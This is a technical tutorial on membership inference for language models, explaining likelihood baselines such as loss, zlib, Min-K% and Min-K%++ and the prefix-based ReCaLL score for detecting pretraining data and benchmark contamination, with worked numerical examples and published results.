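# Detecting memorised pretraining text with prefixes and in-context examples: ReCaLL and related tests compared with likelihood baselines

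## What membership tests measure

Membership inference tries to determine from a model's behaviour whether a given text was in its training data. Texts in that data are called members, and other texts are called non-members. *Our Research on Membership Inference Attacks and Preventing Privacy Leaks*, a post from the research group at the software company JetBrains, traces this work in machine learning to 2017, when Cornell researchers showed that models respond differently to records from their own training set. People use membership tests on large language models to look for private records or copyrighted books in training data, and to check for contamination, which is the presence of an evaluation dataset, or close copies of it, in that data. Some recent tests, such as ReCaLL (2024), build on the probability that a model gives a passage alone. They place other text in front of the passage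 and measure how the model's predictions for the passage change.

An evaluator may want to know whether a model trained on a benchmark that should be new to every model. OpenAI faced this question with SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks that it published in August 2024. Each task comes from a resolved issue in one of 12 open-source Python projects, and the model has to write the fix. In *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), OpenAI had GPT-5 question three other models about every task, with 15 turns to vary its prompts. All three (GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview) reproduced the original fix or exact details of the task description for some tasks. OpenAI concluded that each had trained on at least some of the problems and solutions, and it stopped reporting scores on the benchmark.

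Three questions are easy to run together in a case like this:

1. Was this text in the training data?
2. Was this dataset, or a close copy of it, in the training data?
3. Can the model reproduce the text?

The tester computes a score for a single text from the model's behaviour and calls the text a member if the score passes a threshold. Such scores are noisy. In *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?*, Duan, Suri and colleagues (2024) ran five single-text tests on models of up to 12 billion parameters and found that most did barely better than guessing.

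To test a dataset, the tester pools the scores of many texts so that faint effects can add up. Puerto, Gubri and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Up Membership Inference*, argue that membership inference works on language models only when scores are pooled this way. The result applies to the collection, not to any single text in it, and can still be wrong. Zarzecki, Dubiński and Cygert (2026), in *The Reliability Gap in Benchmark Auditing*, tried three dataset tests on 25 models and got the right answer in 201 of 335 evaluations. None of the three tests could reliably show whether a model had trained on a benchmark's training questions or its test questions.

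An extraction test measures whether a model can reproduce a text by giving it the beginning and checking whether it continues with the rest. Failure is only weak evidence that the model wasn't trained on the text. *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, 2025) tested 14 models on 200 books from Books3, a pirated collection that several of those models were trained on. Most of the models had memorised little of most of the books, although Llama 3.1 70B could produce nearly all of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* from its first few words.

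Reproducing a passage is better evidence of memorisation, provided that the model could not have guessed the text. In *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026) gave OLMo 2 32B, a model with public training data, the openings of Wikipedia passages and checked whether it produced the next ten tokens. It did so for 7.5% of passages from its training data and 1.8% of comparable passages written after its training. It could not have memorised the later passages, so about a quarter of the apparent memorisation on passages this short was ordinary prediction.

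OpenAI's examples vary in the same way. One fix that GPT-5.2 reproduced is a two-line check for a missing username or password, which a good programmer could write from the task description alone. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a code comment word for word, which is much harder to guess. But that comment was in the public source code of Astropy, an astronomy library, until the fix removed it, so a model could have learned it there without training on the benchmark. The examples are strong evidence that some of the text was in the training data, but weaker evidence that the benchmark itself was.

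### Log-likelihood and two example texts

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks. At each position, it assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next, given the tokens so far. To score an existing text, a tester runs it through the model and records the probability assigned to each next token in the text.

Multiplying these numbers gives the probability of the whole text, but the product shrinks very fast. Fifty tokens at 90% each come to about 0.5%. Testers therefore take logarithms, which turn the product into a sum, and divide by the number of tokens so that they can compare texts of different lengths. For a text x of n tokens, the average log-likelihood is

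LL(x) = (1/n) × [log p(x₁) + log p(x₂ | x₁) + … + log p(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)]

LL is negative because the logarithm of a probability below 1 is negative, and it is closer to zero for text that the model predicts well. Many papers report the loss, which is LL with the sign reversed, or the perplexity, which is e raised to the loss. For a given text, each of these three values can be calculated from either of the others.

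Two invented texts, A and B, each five tokens long, show what LL can and cannot do. The model was trained on A but not on B. The entries are natural logarithms of probabilities, so −0.5 means about 61% and −4.0 means about 1.8%.

| Text | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 | Token 4 | Token 5 | LL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (member) | −0.5 | −1.0 | −4.0 | −0.5 | −2.0 | −1.6 |
| B (non-member) | −0.2 | −0.6 | −5.6 | −0.2 | −0.9 | −1.5 |

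The log-probabilities of A add up to −8.0 and those of B to −7.5, so their averages are −1.6 and −1.5. A test that takes higher LL as the sign of membership wrongly ranks B above A, because B is easier text. B might be a stock phrase with one odd name in the middle, and four of its five tokens are more probable than the tokens in the same places in A. Training on A may well have raised its LL from, say, −1.9 to −1.6, but the tester has only the final figure, not the LL the model would have given A without that training. Membership tests differ mainly in how they try to estimate that value.

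Small differences in wording can outweigh the effect of training. Nik Khah (2026), in *Detectable Only Where It Is Confounded*, took sentences from well-known novels, changed one word in each to a near-synonym, such as "house" to "cottage", and checked that the altered sentence appeared nowhere in the training data. In over 90% of pairs the model gave the original a higher LL, by about 0.4 on average, four times the gap between A and B. This difference was the same, within noise, whether the original had appeared once in the training data or a hundred times, so at those counts it came from the novelist's more natural choice of word, not from memorisation.

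### Scoring a test: AUC and true-positive rate

To find out how good a test is, researchers run it on texts whose membership they already know. The usual summary is the AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen member scores above a randomly chosen non-member. Add two more invented texts to the pair above: a member C with an LL of −1.2 and a non-member D with an LL of −2.4. There are four ways to pair a member with a non-member. C beats both B and D, A beats D, and A loses to B. The member wins three pairs out of four, so the AUC is 0.75. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. (The letters stand for "area under the curve", after a plot that leads to the same number. A tie counts as half a win.)

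AUC describes how a test ranks texts without setting a threshold, but anyone who acts on the test has to pick one. With the threshold at −1.4, the LL test flags member C, misses member A and flags neither non-member. Its true-positive rate (TPR), the share of members it flags, is 50%, and its false-positive rate (FPR), the share of non-members it flags, is zero. Lowering the threshold to −1.55 adds only B, a non-member, which raises the FPR to 50%. At −1.7 the test also flags A, so the TPR rises to 100% while the FPR stays at 50%.

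Researchers fix the FPR at a low value, such as 1% or 5%, and report the TPR at that value. In *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles*, Carlini, Chien and colleagues (2021) argued for this practice, using an FPR of 0.1% or less as their example, and found that most earlier tests did poorly by that measure. They objected that average figures do not show whether a test can identify any member with confidence. At an FPR of 5%, a tester who checks 1,000 texts that were not in the training data will wrongly flag about 50 of them as members, and a much higher rate would be unacceptable for most uses.

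AUC and the detection rate at a fixed FPR can rank tests differently. *Uncovering the Tells* (Lau, Pawlicki and colleagues, 2026) compares its own dataset test, LCS, with an earlier one, CoDeC. CoDeC had the slightly higher AUC, 0.961 against 0.952, but at an FPR of 5% it caught 69.8% of the datasets that the models had trained on, while LCS caught 89.3%. Each dataset counts as one item in these figures, so either rate would change if a handful of datasets were classified differently. Even so, somebody who wants to make an accusation would choose LCS on these results.

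A test with an AUC far below 0.5 can still separate members from non-members, but its scores run in the wrong direction. If members score below non-members in nine pairs out of ten, the AUC is 0.10, and reversing the sign of every score raises it to 0.90. *OLMO-DETECT* (Shi, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) reports an AUC of 0.10 for ReCaLL on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. ReCaLL relies on a prefix of non-members disrupting the model's predictions more for members, but the problems share so rigid a format that the prefix served as a worked example and improved the predictions. Shi and colleagues could detect the reversal because they knew the true labels. A tester with an unlabelled benchmark would have missed it and called the members clean, so reversing a score is legitimate only when labelled texts of the same kind have already shown its direction.

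### What the tester can read from the model

Computing LL requires probability access, the ability to obtain the probability of each token of a chosen text. Papers often call this grey-box access because the tester gets the model's output statistics but not its internal weights. Anyone who runs an open-weight model has this access, but Lau and colleagues point out that companies serve frontier models through interfaces that expose little or no log-probability information. The tester then has text-only access and must work from what the model writes.

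Text-only access loses much of the detail in token probabilities. In the example texts, the correct third token has a probability of 1.8% in A and 0.4% in B, but if the model always outputs its most probable token, both count as misses. The first token has a probability of 61% in A and 82% in B, and both count as hits. Repeated sampling can recover some of the lost probabilities, but a continuation with a probability of 0.1% appears about once in a thousand samples, and many members have far lower probabilities.

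### Why pretraining data is hard to detect

Pretraining is the first and longest stage of training, in which a model learns from billions or trillions of tokens, mostly in about one pass. Kim, Li and colleagues (2024) note in *Detecting Training Data of Large Language Models via Expectation Maximization* that a model typically trains on each text only once or a few times, which leaves little trace. Duan and colleagues measured this trace in the Pythia models, whose training data, the Pile, is public. They drew members from the Pile's training portion and non-members from its held-out portion. For the 12-billion-parameter model, loss alone reached an AUC of 0.513 across the whole Pile. In a separate set of models trained for several passes, AUC rose with the number of passes. Fine-tuned models are easier targets for the same reason, since developers often train them for several passes over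 a small dataset.

Better methods improve detection only to a limited extent. Hayes and Shumailov (2025), in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, scaled up one of the strongest known tests, which requires training many additional models for comparison. It beat guessing, but its AUC stayed below 0.7 in practical settings. Shi and colleagues tried methods on matched texts, where members and non-members differed only in membership, as far as the researchers could arrange. The best method had an average AUC of 0.68. The more effective methods reached 0.88 on GSM8K but only 0.50, the level of chance, on a set of academic papers.

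Repetition makes training text easier to detect, but more slowly than one might expect. Nik Khah looked up how many times each sentence from the novels appeared in OLMo 2's training data, then used the loss of the 1-billion-parameter version as a membership test. The AUC was 0.66 for sentences with 1 to 9 copies, 0.59 for 10 to 99 and 0.57 for 100 to 999, with the differences within the error bars. It reached 0.83 only for a dozen famous lines, with a median of about 1,200 copies. Famous lines appear often in every large collection of text, so even there he could not separate the effect of exposure from that of fame.

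The other difficulty is that a text can be partly in the training data. Duan and colleagues found that 32.5% of the seven-word sequences in supposedly unseen Wikipedia articles also occurred somewhere in the training data, as did 76.9% of those in supposedly unseen code from GitHub. *LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant* (2026) describes how new benchmarks soon spread across repositories, discussion forums and derivative datasets, so a developer who excludes the original file may still train on its contents. A new book can also contain text that was already in a model's training data. *Careless People*, published in 2025, opens with a quotation from *The Great Gatsby*, and Cooper and colleagues found that models released earlier could complete the quotation.

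Removing exact copies of a passage from the training data does not always stop a model from completing it. In *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*, Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025) collected passages that a model could complete word for word, removed every exact copy from the training data and trained a new model from scratch. The new model still completed about 40% of them. Near-duplicates and shorter overlapping fragments remained in the data, and some passages, such as counting sequences, could be completed without memorisation. With a stricter filter that also removed partial matches, the figure fell to about 1%. Whether those passages were members of the second training set depends on the definition of membership, so a tester has to choose one before interpreting a result. Cooper and colleagues (2026) choose a length and a tolerance,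 and count a text as a member if the training data contains any sequence of that length that differs from it by no more than the tolerance.

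## Likelihood baselines to compute first

A likelihood baseline is a membership score that uses only the model's probabilities for the text itself, with no prefix. A prefix test takes more compute and involves more choices, so it has to beat these scores to be worth running. The table lists the common baselines, with each formula written so that a higher value suggests a member. Papers often reverse the sign, so a formula copied from one may need its sign flipped.

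| Baseline | Score | Cost beyond one pass of the text through the model |
|---|---|---|
| Loss | LL(x) | none |
| zlib | LL(x) / Z(x), where Z(x) is the compressed size of the text in bits | compressing the text |
| Lowercase | LL(x) − LL(x in lower case) | one more pass |
| Reference model | LL(x) − LL of x under a second model | one pass through the second model |
| Neighbourhood | LL(x) − average LL of altered copies of x | one pass for each copy |
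| Min-K% | average log-probability of the k% least likely tokens | none |
| Min-K%++ | the same kind of average, after standardising each token's log-probability | none, but it needs the probabilities of the whole vocabulary |

### Plain loss

Loss is the simplest baseline, and it gets the example pair wrong by ranking text B above text A.

Yeom, Giacomelli and colleagues (2017), in *Privacy Risk in Machine Learning*, worked out how well a test of this kind can do. Their attacker calls a record a non-member with a probability equal to the record's loss divided by the largest possible loss. The TPR minus the FPR then equals

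(average loss on new data − average loss on training data) / largest possible loss

The test therefore works only to the extent that the model does better on its training data than on new data. If an image classifier labels 99% of its training images correctly but only 90% of new ones, and the loss is 1 for a wrong label and 0 for a right one, the attacker's TPR exceeds the FPR by 9 percentage points. Pretraining leaves a much smaller gap, which fits the near-chance result that Duan and colleagues got for loss on the Pile. Other tests can still work when the gap is small. Yeom and colleagues also constructed a training algorithm whose models generalise well but reveal membership to an attacker who shares its keys.

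### zlib and lowercase

Text can also have a low loss because it is easy to predict, even if the model hasn't memorised it. In *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models*, Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2020) searched the output of GPT-2 for memorised passages. They generated 200,000 samples with each of three methods, ranked them by six scores, and inspected 100 highly ranked samples for each combination of method and score. With the simplest generation method, only 9 of the 100 samples chosen by perplexity were memorised. Most of the false positives were repetitive text, such as "I love you" over and over.

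Their zlib score corrects for repetition by dividing a text's LL by its compressed size in bits. zlib is a common compression program that replaces a repeated string with a short pointer to its earlier occurrence, so repetitive text compresses to very few bits. Suppose a repeated phrase has an LL of −0.3 and compresses to 200 bits, while a news paragraph of the same length has an LL of −1.5 and compresses to 2,000 bits. The phrase scores −0.0015 and the paragraph −0.00075, so the paragraph now ranks first. Among the same GPT-2 samples, the zlib score raised the number of memorised texts from 9 to 59 in 100. These counts cover only the top-ranked samples of the model's own output, so they do not measure how well the score sorts a fixed set of candidate texts.

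zlib only exploits repetition within the text. A stock phrase that appears on thousands of websites but contains no repeats compresses no better than a new sentence, so zlib offers little help with text B. Most of what it found in GPT-2 was common material such as headlines and software licences. It is also sensitive to length, because LL is an average per token while the compressed size grows with the text. Doubling the length of an ordinary text roughly halves its distance from zero and makes it look more like a member. Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues avoided this because all their samples had 256 tokens. A tester with texts of mixed lengths should cut them to one length first.

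The lowercase score compares how well the model predicts a text with how well it predicts a lowercase copy. A model that has memorised an error log, for example, should find the copy much harder to predict because the exact capitals are missing. But a model also predicts capitals in names and headlines it has never seen. Text that is already in lower case always scores zero, and the method does not apply to Chinese. Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues also tried using the lowest perplexity over any 50 consecutive tokens, which helps when a memorised passage is surrounded by unfamiliar text.

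### Reference models and altered copies

A reference model gives a more direct estimate of what the LL would have been without training on the text. Suppose a second model that trained on neither text gives A an LL of −1.9 and B an LL of −1.5. Subtracting these from the original LLs leaves 0.3 for A and 0 for B, so A ranks first. Some papers divide the two LLs instead, which can change the ranking, so a report should state which version it uses. For example, a text with LLs of −1.0 and −1.5 under the two models ranks above one with −3.0 and −3.6 by division, but below it by subtraction.

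A good reference model is hard to find. Mattern, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2023), in *Membership Inference Attacks against Language Models via Neighbourhood Comparison*, fine-tuned a small GPT-2 on news summaries and tried several reference models. One trained on other summaries from the same collection and categories reached an AUC of 0.94. References trained on other categories of news or on a different news collection reached 0.78 and 0.75, about the same as the original GPT-2 with no news training (0.76). Plain loss reached 0.64. Someone testing the pretraining data of a commercial model can rarely train a reference as close to the target as the first one.

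The same researchers proposed comparing the text with altered copies of itself instead. BERT, a model that predicts words from the context on both sides, generates 100 copies with one word changed in each. The score is the LL of the original minus the average LL of the copies. On the news summaries, this test caught 8.3% of members at an FPR of 1%, compared with 3.5% for loss. It caught 3.0% with five copies, and 4.1% with 100 copies that each had two words changed.

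The method assumes that the original and its altered copies would be about equally likely if the model had never seen the original. Nik Khah's one-word swaps in novels cast doubt on this, since the model's preference for the original word did not grow with exposure. A non-member can therefore get a clearly positive score, and the comparison separates members from non-members only if training strengthens this preference. Fine-tuning for several passes strengthens it more than pretraining does, so the results on news summaries are likely to overstate how well the method detects pretraining text.

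### Min-K%

Shi, Ajith and colleagues (2023) proposed the Min-K% score in *Detecting Pretraining Data from Large Language Models*. It is the average log-probability of the k% of tokens in a text with the lowest log-probabilities. The score is based on the hypothesis that an unseen text usually contains a few words to which the model assigns low probability, while a text from the pretraining data contains fewer of them.

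With k at 40%, the test keeps two of the five tokens in each example text. For A they are −4.0 and −2.0, with an average of −3.0. For B they are −5.6 and −0.9, with an average of −3.25. A now ranks first, because B's easy tokens no longer make up for its odd name. But the answer depends on k:

| Share of tokens kept | 20% | 40% | 60% | 80% | 100% (plain LL) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (member) | −4.00 | −3.00 | −2.33 | −1.88 | −1.60 |
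| B (non-member) | −5.60 | −3.25 | −2.37 | −1.83 | −1.50 |

When k is above 60%, the order reverses and the test gives the same wrong result as loss. Shi, Ajith and colleagues compared values of k from 10% to 50% on a separate validation set, using one LLaMA model, then used 20% in all other experiments. Most later papers also use 20%.

"Detecting Pretraining Data from Large Language Models" tests Min-K% on WikiMIA, a set of Wikipedia articles about events, in which members date from before 2017 and non-members from 2023 onwards. Min-K% had an average AUC of 0.72 across five models, compared with 0.67 for loss and 0.61 for the lowercase score. Because the two groups differ in date as well as membership, none of these figures measures memorisation alone. When ChatGPT paraphrased the texts, the AUC of Min-K% fell by at most 0.02 on any model, even though paraphrasing removes much of the exact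 wording that a model could have memorised.

Common words can make a non-member look memorised under Min-K% as easily as under loss. If an ordinary noun with a log-probability of −1.5 replaced the odd name in B, B's two least likely tokens would average −1.2. B would then score much higher than A, even though it would still be a non-member.

### Min-K%++

Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Min-K%++*, judge each token against the alternatives that the model considered at that position. The calculation has five steps:

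1. Take the logarithm of the probability of every token in the vocabulary.
2. Average these logarithms, weighting each by the token's own probability. Call the result μ.
3. Compute their standard deviation, σ, with the same weights.
4. Subtract μ from the log-probability of the token that actually comes next, and divide by σ.
5. Repeat this for every position in the text and average the lowest k% of the results.

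Suppose the actual next token has a probability of 20% at two positions. At the first, eight other tokens have 10% each, so the actual token is the most likely. At the second, a single other token has 80%, so the actual token is a distant second. The log-probability is −1.61 in both cases, so loss and Min-K% treat them alike. For the first position, μ is −2.16 and σ is 0.28, which gives a score of +2.0. For the second, μ is −0.50 and σ is 0.55, which gives −2.0.

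Zhang, Sun and colleagues justify this comparison by arguing that training turns each training example into a local peak of probability, so changing any one part of it makes it less likely. They derive this from a known link between maximum-likelihood training and another objective, score matching. Minimising that objective pushes the slope of the log-probability at a training point towards zero and makes its curvature negative. The derivation applies to continuous data. They checked it on an image generator by altering single pixels of training images, and the likelihood fell. Words are discrete and have no such slope, so the argument extends to text only by analogy, with a training token expected to be more probable than the alternatives. Dividing by σ puts confident and uncertain positions on a common scale.

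The normalisation also discards information. If the model gives the actual token 99% probability and the other tokens share the rest equally, the score is 0.1, far below the +2.0 for the token with 20% probability. A passage the model can recite perfectly therefore gets token scores slightly above zero. It will still usually score higher than ordinary text, whose least likely tokens score well below zero.

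On the 32-word texts in WikiMIA, Min-K%++ had an average AUC of 0.783, against 0.678 for Min-K%. The gain was between 0.14 and 0.17 on three LLaMA models and about 0.04 on the other two models. Min-K%++ was also less sensitive to k than Min-K%, with an AUC between 0.821 and 0.848 on LLaMA-13B for all the values tried.

The last line of the paper's pseudo-code needs correcting. It multiplies the list of scores by k and then takes the list's length, instead of multiplying the length by k, so it keeps every token.

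### Scores that use word frequency, order or entropy

DC-PDD (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024, *Pretraining Data Detection for Large Language Models*) tries to fix the problem with common words. It multiplies the model's probability for each token by −log f, where f is the token's share of a large public collection of text. A token that the model gives a probability of 20% scores 0.92 if it makes up one in a hundred tokens of the collection, and 2.8 if it makes up one in a million. The method then caps each score and averages over the first occurrence of each token, since words become easier to predict once they have appeared. The recommended cap of 0.01 is so low that a one-in-a-million token reaches it at a probability of only 0.07%. In practice, the score therefore mostly measures what share of a text's distinct tokens the model gives more than a very small probability, which makes it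 more similar to Min-K% than it looks from the formula.

DC-PDD needs only the probability of each actual token, so it could run on GPT-3, whose interface did not return the full distribution that Min-K%++ requires. It beat Min-K% by 0.699 to 0.643 on Chinese patents with Baichuan-13B, but lost by 0.697 to 0.715 on WikiMIA with LLaMA-13B. Both benchmarks separate members from non-members by date.

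All the scores so far ignore the order of the model's probabilities, so shuffling the five numbers for text A would leave its LL and Min-K% unchanged. CAMIA, from *Context-Aware Membership Inference Attacks against Pre-trained Large Language Models* (2024), also tracks how the loss changes through the text. A low loss in the opening words is more suspicious than a low loss near the end, where the model has more context to predict from.

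*Detecting Pretraining Data in Large Language Models from a Free-Energy Perspective* (Ke, Liu and colleagues, September 2026) proposes a score close to Min-K%++. It subtracts half the entropy from each token's loss, then averages over first occurrences. Entropy measures how widely the model spreads its probability over the vocabulary. A low average suggests a member. The entropy is μ from Min-K%++ with the sign reversed, so the score applies half of the same correction. Unlike Min-K%++, it does not divide by σ or select the lowest tokens. The term "free energy" comes from physics, where it means energy minus temperature times entropy.

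The paper's main addition is an account of when such a correction helps. Hard passages tend to raise both loss and entropy, so subtracting some of the entropy cancels variation that has nothing to do with membership. If λ is the fraction subtracted, the variance of the difference between a non-member's score and a member's becomes

V(loss) − 2λ × C + λ² × V(entropy)

where V(loss) and V(entropy) are the variances of the differences in loss and in entropy, and C is the covariance of those two differences. The variance falls as long as C is positive and λ is below 2C / V(entropy). On WikiMIA, half the entropy cut it to 47% of its original value. The average difference between members and non-members also shrank, so the separation relative to the spread improved by only 19%.

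With GPT-NeoX-20B, the entropy correction raised the AUC of plain loss from 0.685 to 0.723, and counting only first occurrences raised it to 0.743. Across five models and all text lengths, the new score averaged 0.696, while Min-K% and Min-K%++ were nearly equal at 0.676 and 0.677. None of the five models was a LLaMA model, which supports the suspicion that the large advantage of Min-K%++ is specific to that family.

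### Which baselines to report

Every prefix score should be reported alongside loss, zlib and Min-K% with k at 20%, plus Min-K%++ where the full next-token distribution is available. All four come from a single pass of the text through the model, which ReCaLL requires anyway. Reporting only the newest baseline can make a prefix score look better than it is. On the matched texts of Shi, Xiang and colleagues, zlib had the highest average AUC of any method that needs no labelled examples, at 0.68, compared with 0.65 for loss and 0.56 for Min-K%++.

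A reference model is worth adding if a suitable one exists, since it takes about as much compute as a prefix test. A smaller model from the same family is a doubtful choice because it probably trained on the same texts, and subtracting its LL removes part of the effect the tester wants to measure. Zhang, Sun and colleagues used LLaMA-7B as the reference for LLaMA-13B and got an AUC of 0.579 on 32-word texts, compared with 0.675 for plain loss. The neighbourhood score is optional, since it did slightly worse than loss on the pretraining data of Pythia 6.9B and took 25 times the compute.

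All scores should use the same texts, cut to the same length, and the same start-of-text marker. Without this marker, the model gives no probability for the first token. Results should include the TPR at a low FPR as well as the AUC, because the two can rank scores differently. On 32-word texts with Pythia-12B, Min-K%++ had a higher AUC than Min-K%, but at an FPR of 5% Min-K% detected 23.0% of members and Min-K%++ detected 18.6%.

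The tester must also fix k, the reference model and any other settings before looking at the test results. Trying several settings and reporting the best result inflates the AUC even if none of them works. With 125 members and 125 non-members, the AUC of a useless score averages 0.5, with a standard deviation of about 0.04. The highest AUC among eight independent useless scores would average about 0.55. Scores from different reference models on the same texts are correlated, which reduces this inflation but doesn't remove it. Zhang, Sun and colleagues point out that the published reference-model results on one widely used benchmark came from trying eight models and keeping the best.

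DC-PDD's results can depend a good deal on its cap. Its main result on books, an AUC of 0.725 with GPT-3, uses a cap of 10, the best of five values tried on that same benchmark. With the cap of 0.01 that Zhang, Zhang and colleagues recommend for practical use, the AUC is 0.676, only slightly above the lowercase score's 0.671. *Gap-K%* (2026) keeps k at 20% but averages over windows of 6 tokens for LLaMA models and 3 for others, because those sizes gave near-optimal results within each family. Someone testing a model from a new family would not have such results for choosing a window size.

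Testers can avoid tuning a baseline on the test texts by using its published default settings or by tuning it on separate labelled texts. Ke and colleagues subtracted half the entropy throughout, although a weight of 0.8 would have scored higher on WikiMIA. Shi, Xiang and colleagues set aside about a tenth of each dataset for development and tested on the rest. If a tester tunes the prefix on such a development set, they should tune the baselines on it too.

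## Computing the ReCaLL score

ReCaLL, short for "relative conditional log-likelihood", compares a text's log-likelihood with and without unseen text in front of it. Xie, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *RECALL*, based the test on the observation that placing unseen text before a passage usually lowers the passage's log-likelihood more if the model has trained on that passage. The test needs access to the model's probabilities, but not a second model or altered copies of the text.

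### The procedure

1. Collect a few texts that the model is known not to have trained on, and join them end to end into one prefix, P. Each text is one shot.
2. Run each target text x through the model alone and compute LL(x).
3. Run P followed by x through the model and average the log-probabilities of the tokens in x. The tokens of P serve only as context. For a target of n tokens, this gives

LL(x | P) = (1/n) × [log p(x₁ | P) + log p(x₂ | P, x₁) + … + log p(xₙ | P, x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)]

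4. Divide the second value by the first:

ReCaLL(x) = LL(x | P) / LL(x)

5. Rank the texts by this score. A higher score suggests a member.

Here are the two example texts from earlier, with invented values for each token after a prefix:

| Text | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 | Token 4 | Token 5 | LL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (member), alone | −0.5 | −1.0 | −4.0 | −0.5 | −2.0 | −1.60 |
| A (member), after P | −1.4 | −1.5 | −4.1 | −0.7 | −2.3 | −2.00 |
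| B (non-member), alone | −0.2 | −0.6 | −5.6 | −0.2 | −0.9 | −1.50 |
| B (non-member), after P | −0.3 | −0.7 | −5.7 | −0.2 | −0.9 | −1.56 |

The score is −2.00 / −1.60 = 1.25 for A and −1.56 / −1.50 = 1.04 for B. A ranks first, whereas ranking by loss put B first. Both LLs are negative, so the ratio is positive, and a larger fall in LL moves it further above 1. If the prefix makes a text easier to predict, the score drops below 1, as it does for some non-members. B is a non-member and still scores above 1, so 1 is not a natural threshold. The tester needs labelled examples to set a threshold, and without them the score can only rank texts.

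Every target gets the same prefix. When Xie and colleagues instead gave each target its own randomly chosen prefix, the AUC on 32-word texts with Pythia-12B fell from 0.882 to 0.690. They suggest that each prefix shifts the scores by a different amount, so no single threshold works for all the texts. However, they drew the individual prefixes from the whole dataset, which includes members, and that alone could have lowered the AUC.

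### Mistakes in the calculation

Most software for language models returns an average over the whole input, so it is easy to include the prefix by accident. Suppose P has 45 tokens with an average log-probability of −3.0. Averaging over all 50 tokens gives −2.90 for A and −2.86 for B. Dividing by LL(x) gives 1.81 and 1.90, so B again ranks first. The prefix adds the same large amount to every numerator, so the numerators hardly differ, and dividing by LL(x) ranks the texts much as plain loss would.

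Both averages must also cover the same tokens. If the tester omits the start-of-text marker, the average for A covers four tokens without the prefix and five with it, and the score is −2.00 / −1.875 = 1.07 instead of 1.25. Converting x into tokens separately and appending them to the tokens of P is safest, because joining the raw texts can change how the software splits words at the boundary.

The tester must not score texts that appear in the prefix. A model can easily copy a passage that is already in its context, so both LL(x | P) and the score for such a text would be close to zero. The text would count as a correctly identified non-member regardless of what the model had learned in training. With 12 such texts among 111 non-members, a score that is otherwise no better than chance would reach an AUC of about 0.55.

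A related error appears in the code for MIMIR, the benchmark that Duan and colleagues built from the Pile. Its simplified version of ReCaLL takes the prefix from the non-members in the evaluation set. *(Token-Level) InfoRMIA* (2025) leaves ReCaLL out of its comparison because it argues that the prefix leaks information about the labels. Xie and colleagues also took prefixes from the test set, but they removed those texts before scoring the rest. Kim and colleagues still consider this an unfair advantage over tests that use no labels.

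### Ratio or difference

A tester could also subtract the two LLs instead of dividing them. The ratio is related to the difference by

ReCaLL(x) = 1 + [LL(x) − LL(x | P)] / |LL(x)|

The term in square brackets is the fall in LL. Dividing it by the size of LL(x) makes the same fall count for more when the text was easy to predict in the first place. A third text, E, shows how much this matters:

| Text | LL(x) | LL(x \| P) | Fall | Ratio |
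|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −1.60 | −2.00 | 0.40 | 1.25 |
| B | −1.50 | −1.56 | 0.06 | 1.04 |
| E | −0.10 | −0.16 | 0.06 | 1.60 |

A ranks first by difference, and B and E tie. E ranks first by ratio, by a wide margin, even though its LL fell no further than B's. That ranking is right if E is a software licence that the model has memorised, but wrong if E is an unseen page that repeats one phrase. The ratio magnifies a small rise in LL in the same way, so a change from −0.16 to −0.10 gives a score of 0.63.

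The ratio also contains part of the loss baseline. Among texts whose LL falls by the same amount, it ranks those with the highest LL first, as loss does. A ReCaLL result above chance could therefore come partly from loss alone. If the tester saves both LLs for every text, they can compute the difference without running the model again and check whether the prefix contributes anything. Texts with an LL(x) very close to zero are worth inspecting manually before anyone reports them as members.

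### Results on WikiMIA

Xie and colleagues tested ReCaLL on WikiMIA texts of 32, 64 and 128 words, using six models with between 1.4 and 66 billion parameters. Five were transformers, the standard architecture for language models, and the sixth was Mamba, which has a different design. WikiMIA has no separate validation set, so for each model and length they set aside 12 randomly chosen non-members as candidates for the prefix. They tried every number of shots from 1 to 12 and reported the best result.

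The table gives averages over the six models, with the TPR at an FPR of 1%.

| Score | AUC, 32 words | AUC, 64 words | AUC, 128 words | TPR, 32 words | TPR, 64 words | TPR, 128 words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReCaLL | 0.901 | 0.913 | 0.900 | 17.5% | 15.4% | 16.9% |
| Min-K%++ | 0.753 | 0.759 | 0.752 | 6.6% | 10.6% | 3.2% |
| Min-K% | 0.678 | 0.676 | 0.712 | 7.5% | 7.3% | 4.0% |
| zlib | 0.663 | 0.653 | 0.698 | 5.7% | 8.3% | 6.4% |
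| Loss | 0.659 | 0.638 | 0.675 | 6.1% | 4.4% | 3.4% |

ReCaLL had a higher AUC than every baseline on every model and at every text length. Its lead was smallest on the LLaMA models, where Min-K%++ is unusually strong. On 32-word texts, ReCaLL scored 0.922 with LLaMA-13B, compared with 0.848 for the best baseline. With Pythia-6.9B, the scores were 0.916 and 0.703. ReCaLL's weakest results came from the largest model, OPT-66B, with AUCs of 0.851, 0.799 and 0.810 at the three text lengths. Like the baselines' scores, these figures may partly reflect the difference in dates between WikiMIA's member and non-member texts.

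The results at an FPR of 1% are less consistent. At least one baseline detected more members than ReCaLL in six of the 18 combinations of model and length. On 128-word texts, ReCaLL detected 33.3% of members with Pythia-6.9B but only 1.0% with LLaMA-30B, although the two AUCs were almost the same (0.926 and 0.912). Part of this variation comes from the benchmark's small size. WikiMIA has only 250 texts of this length, 111 of them non-members (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2024, *CON-RECALL*). With 12 non-members set aside for prefixes, an FPR of 1% allows a single false positive, so one unusual non-member can determine the threshold.

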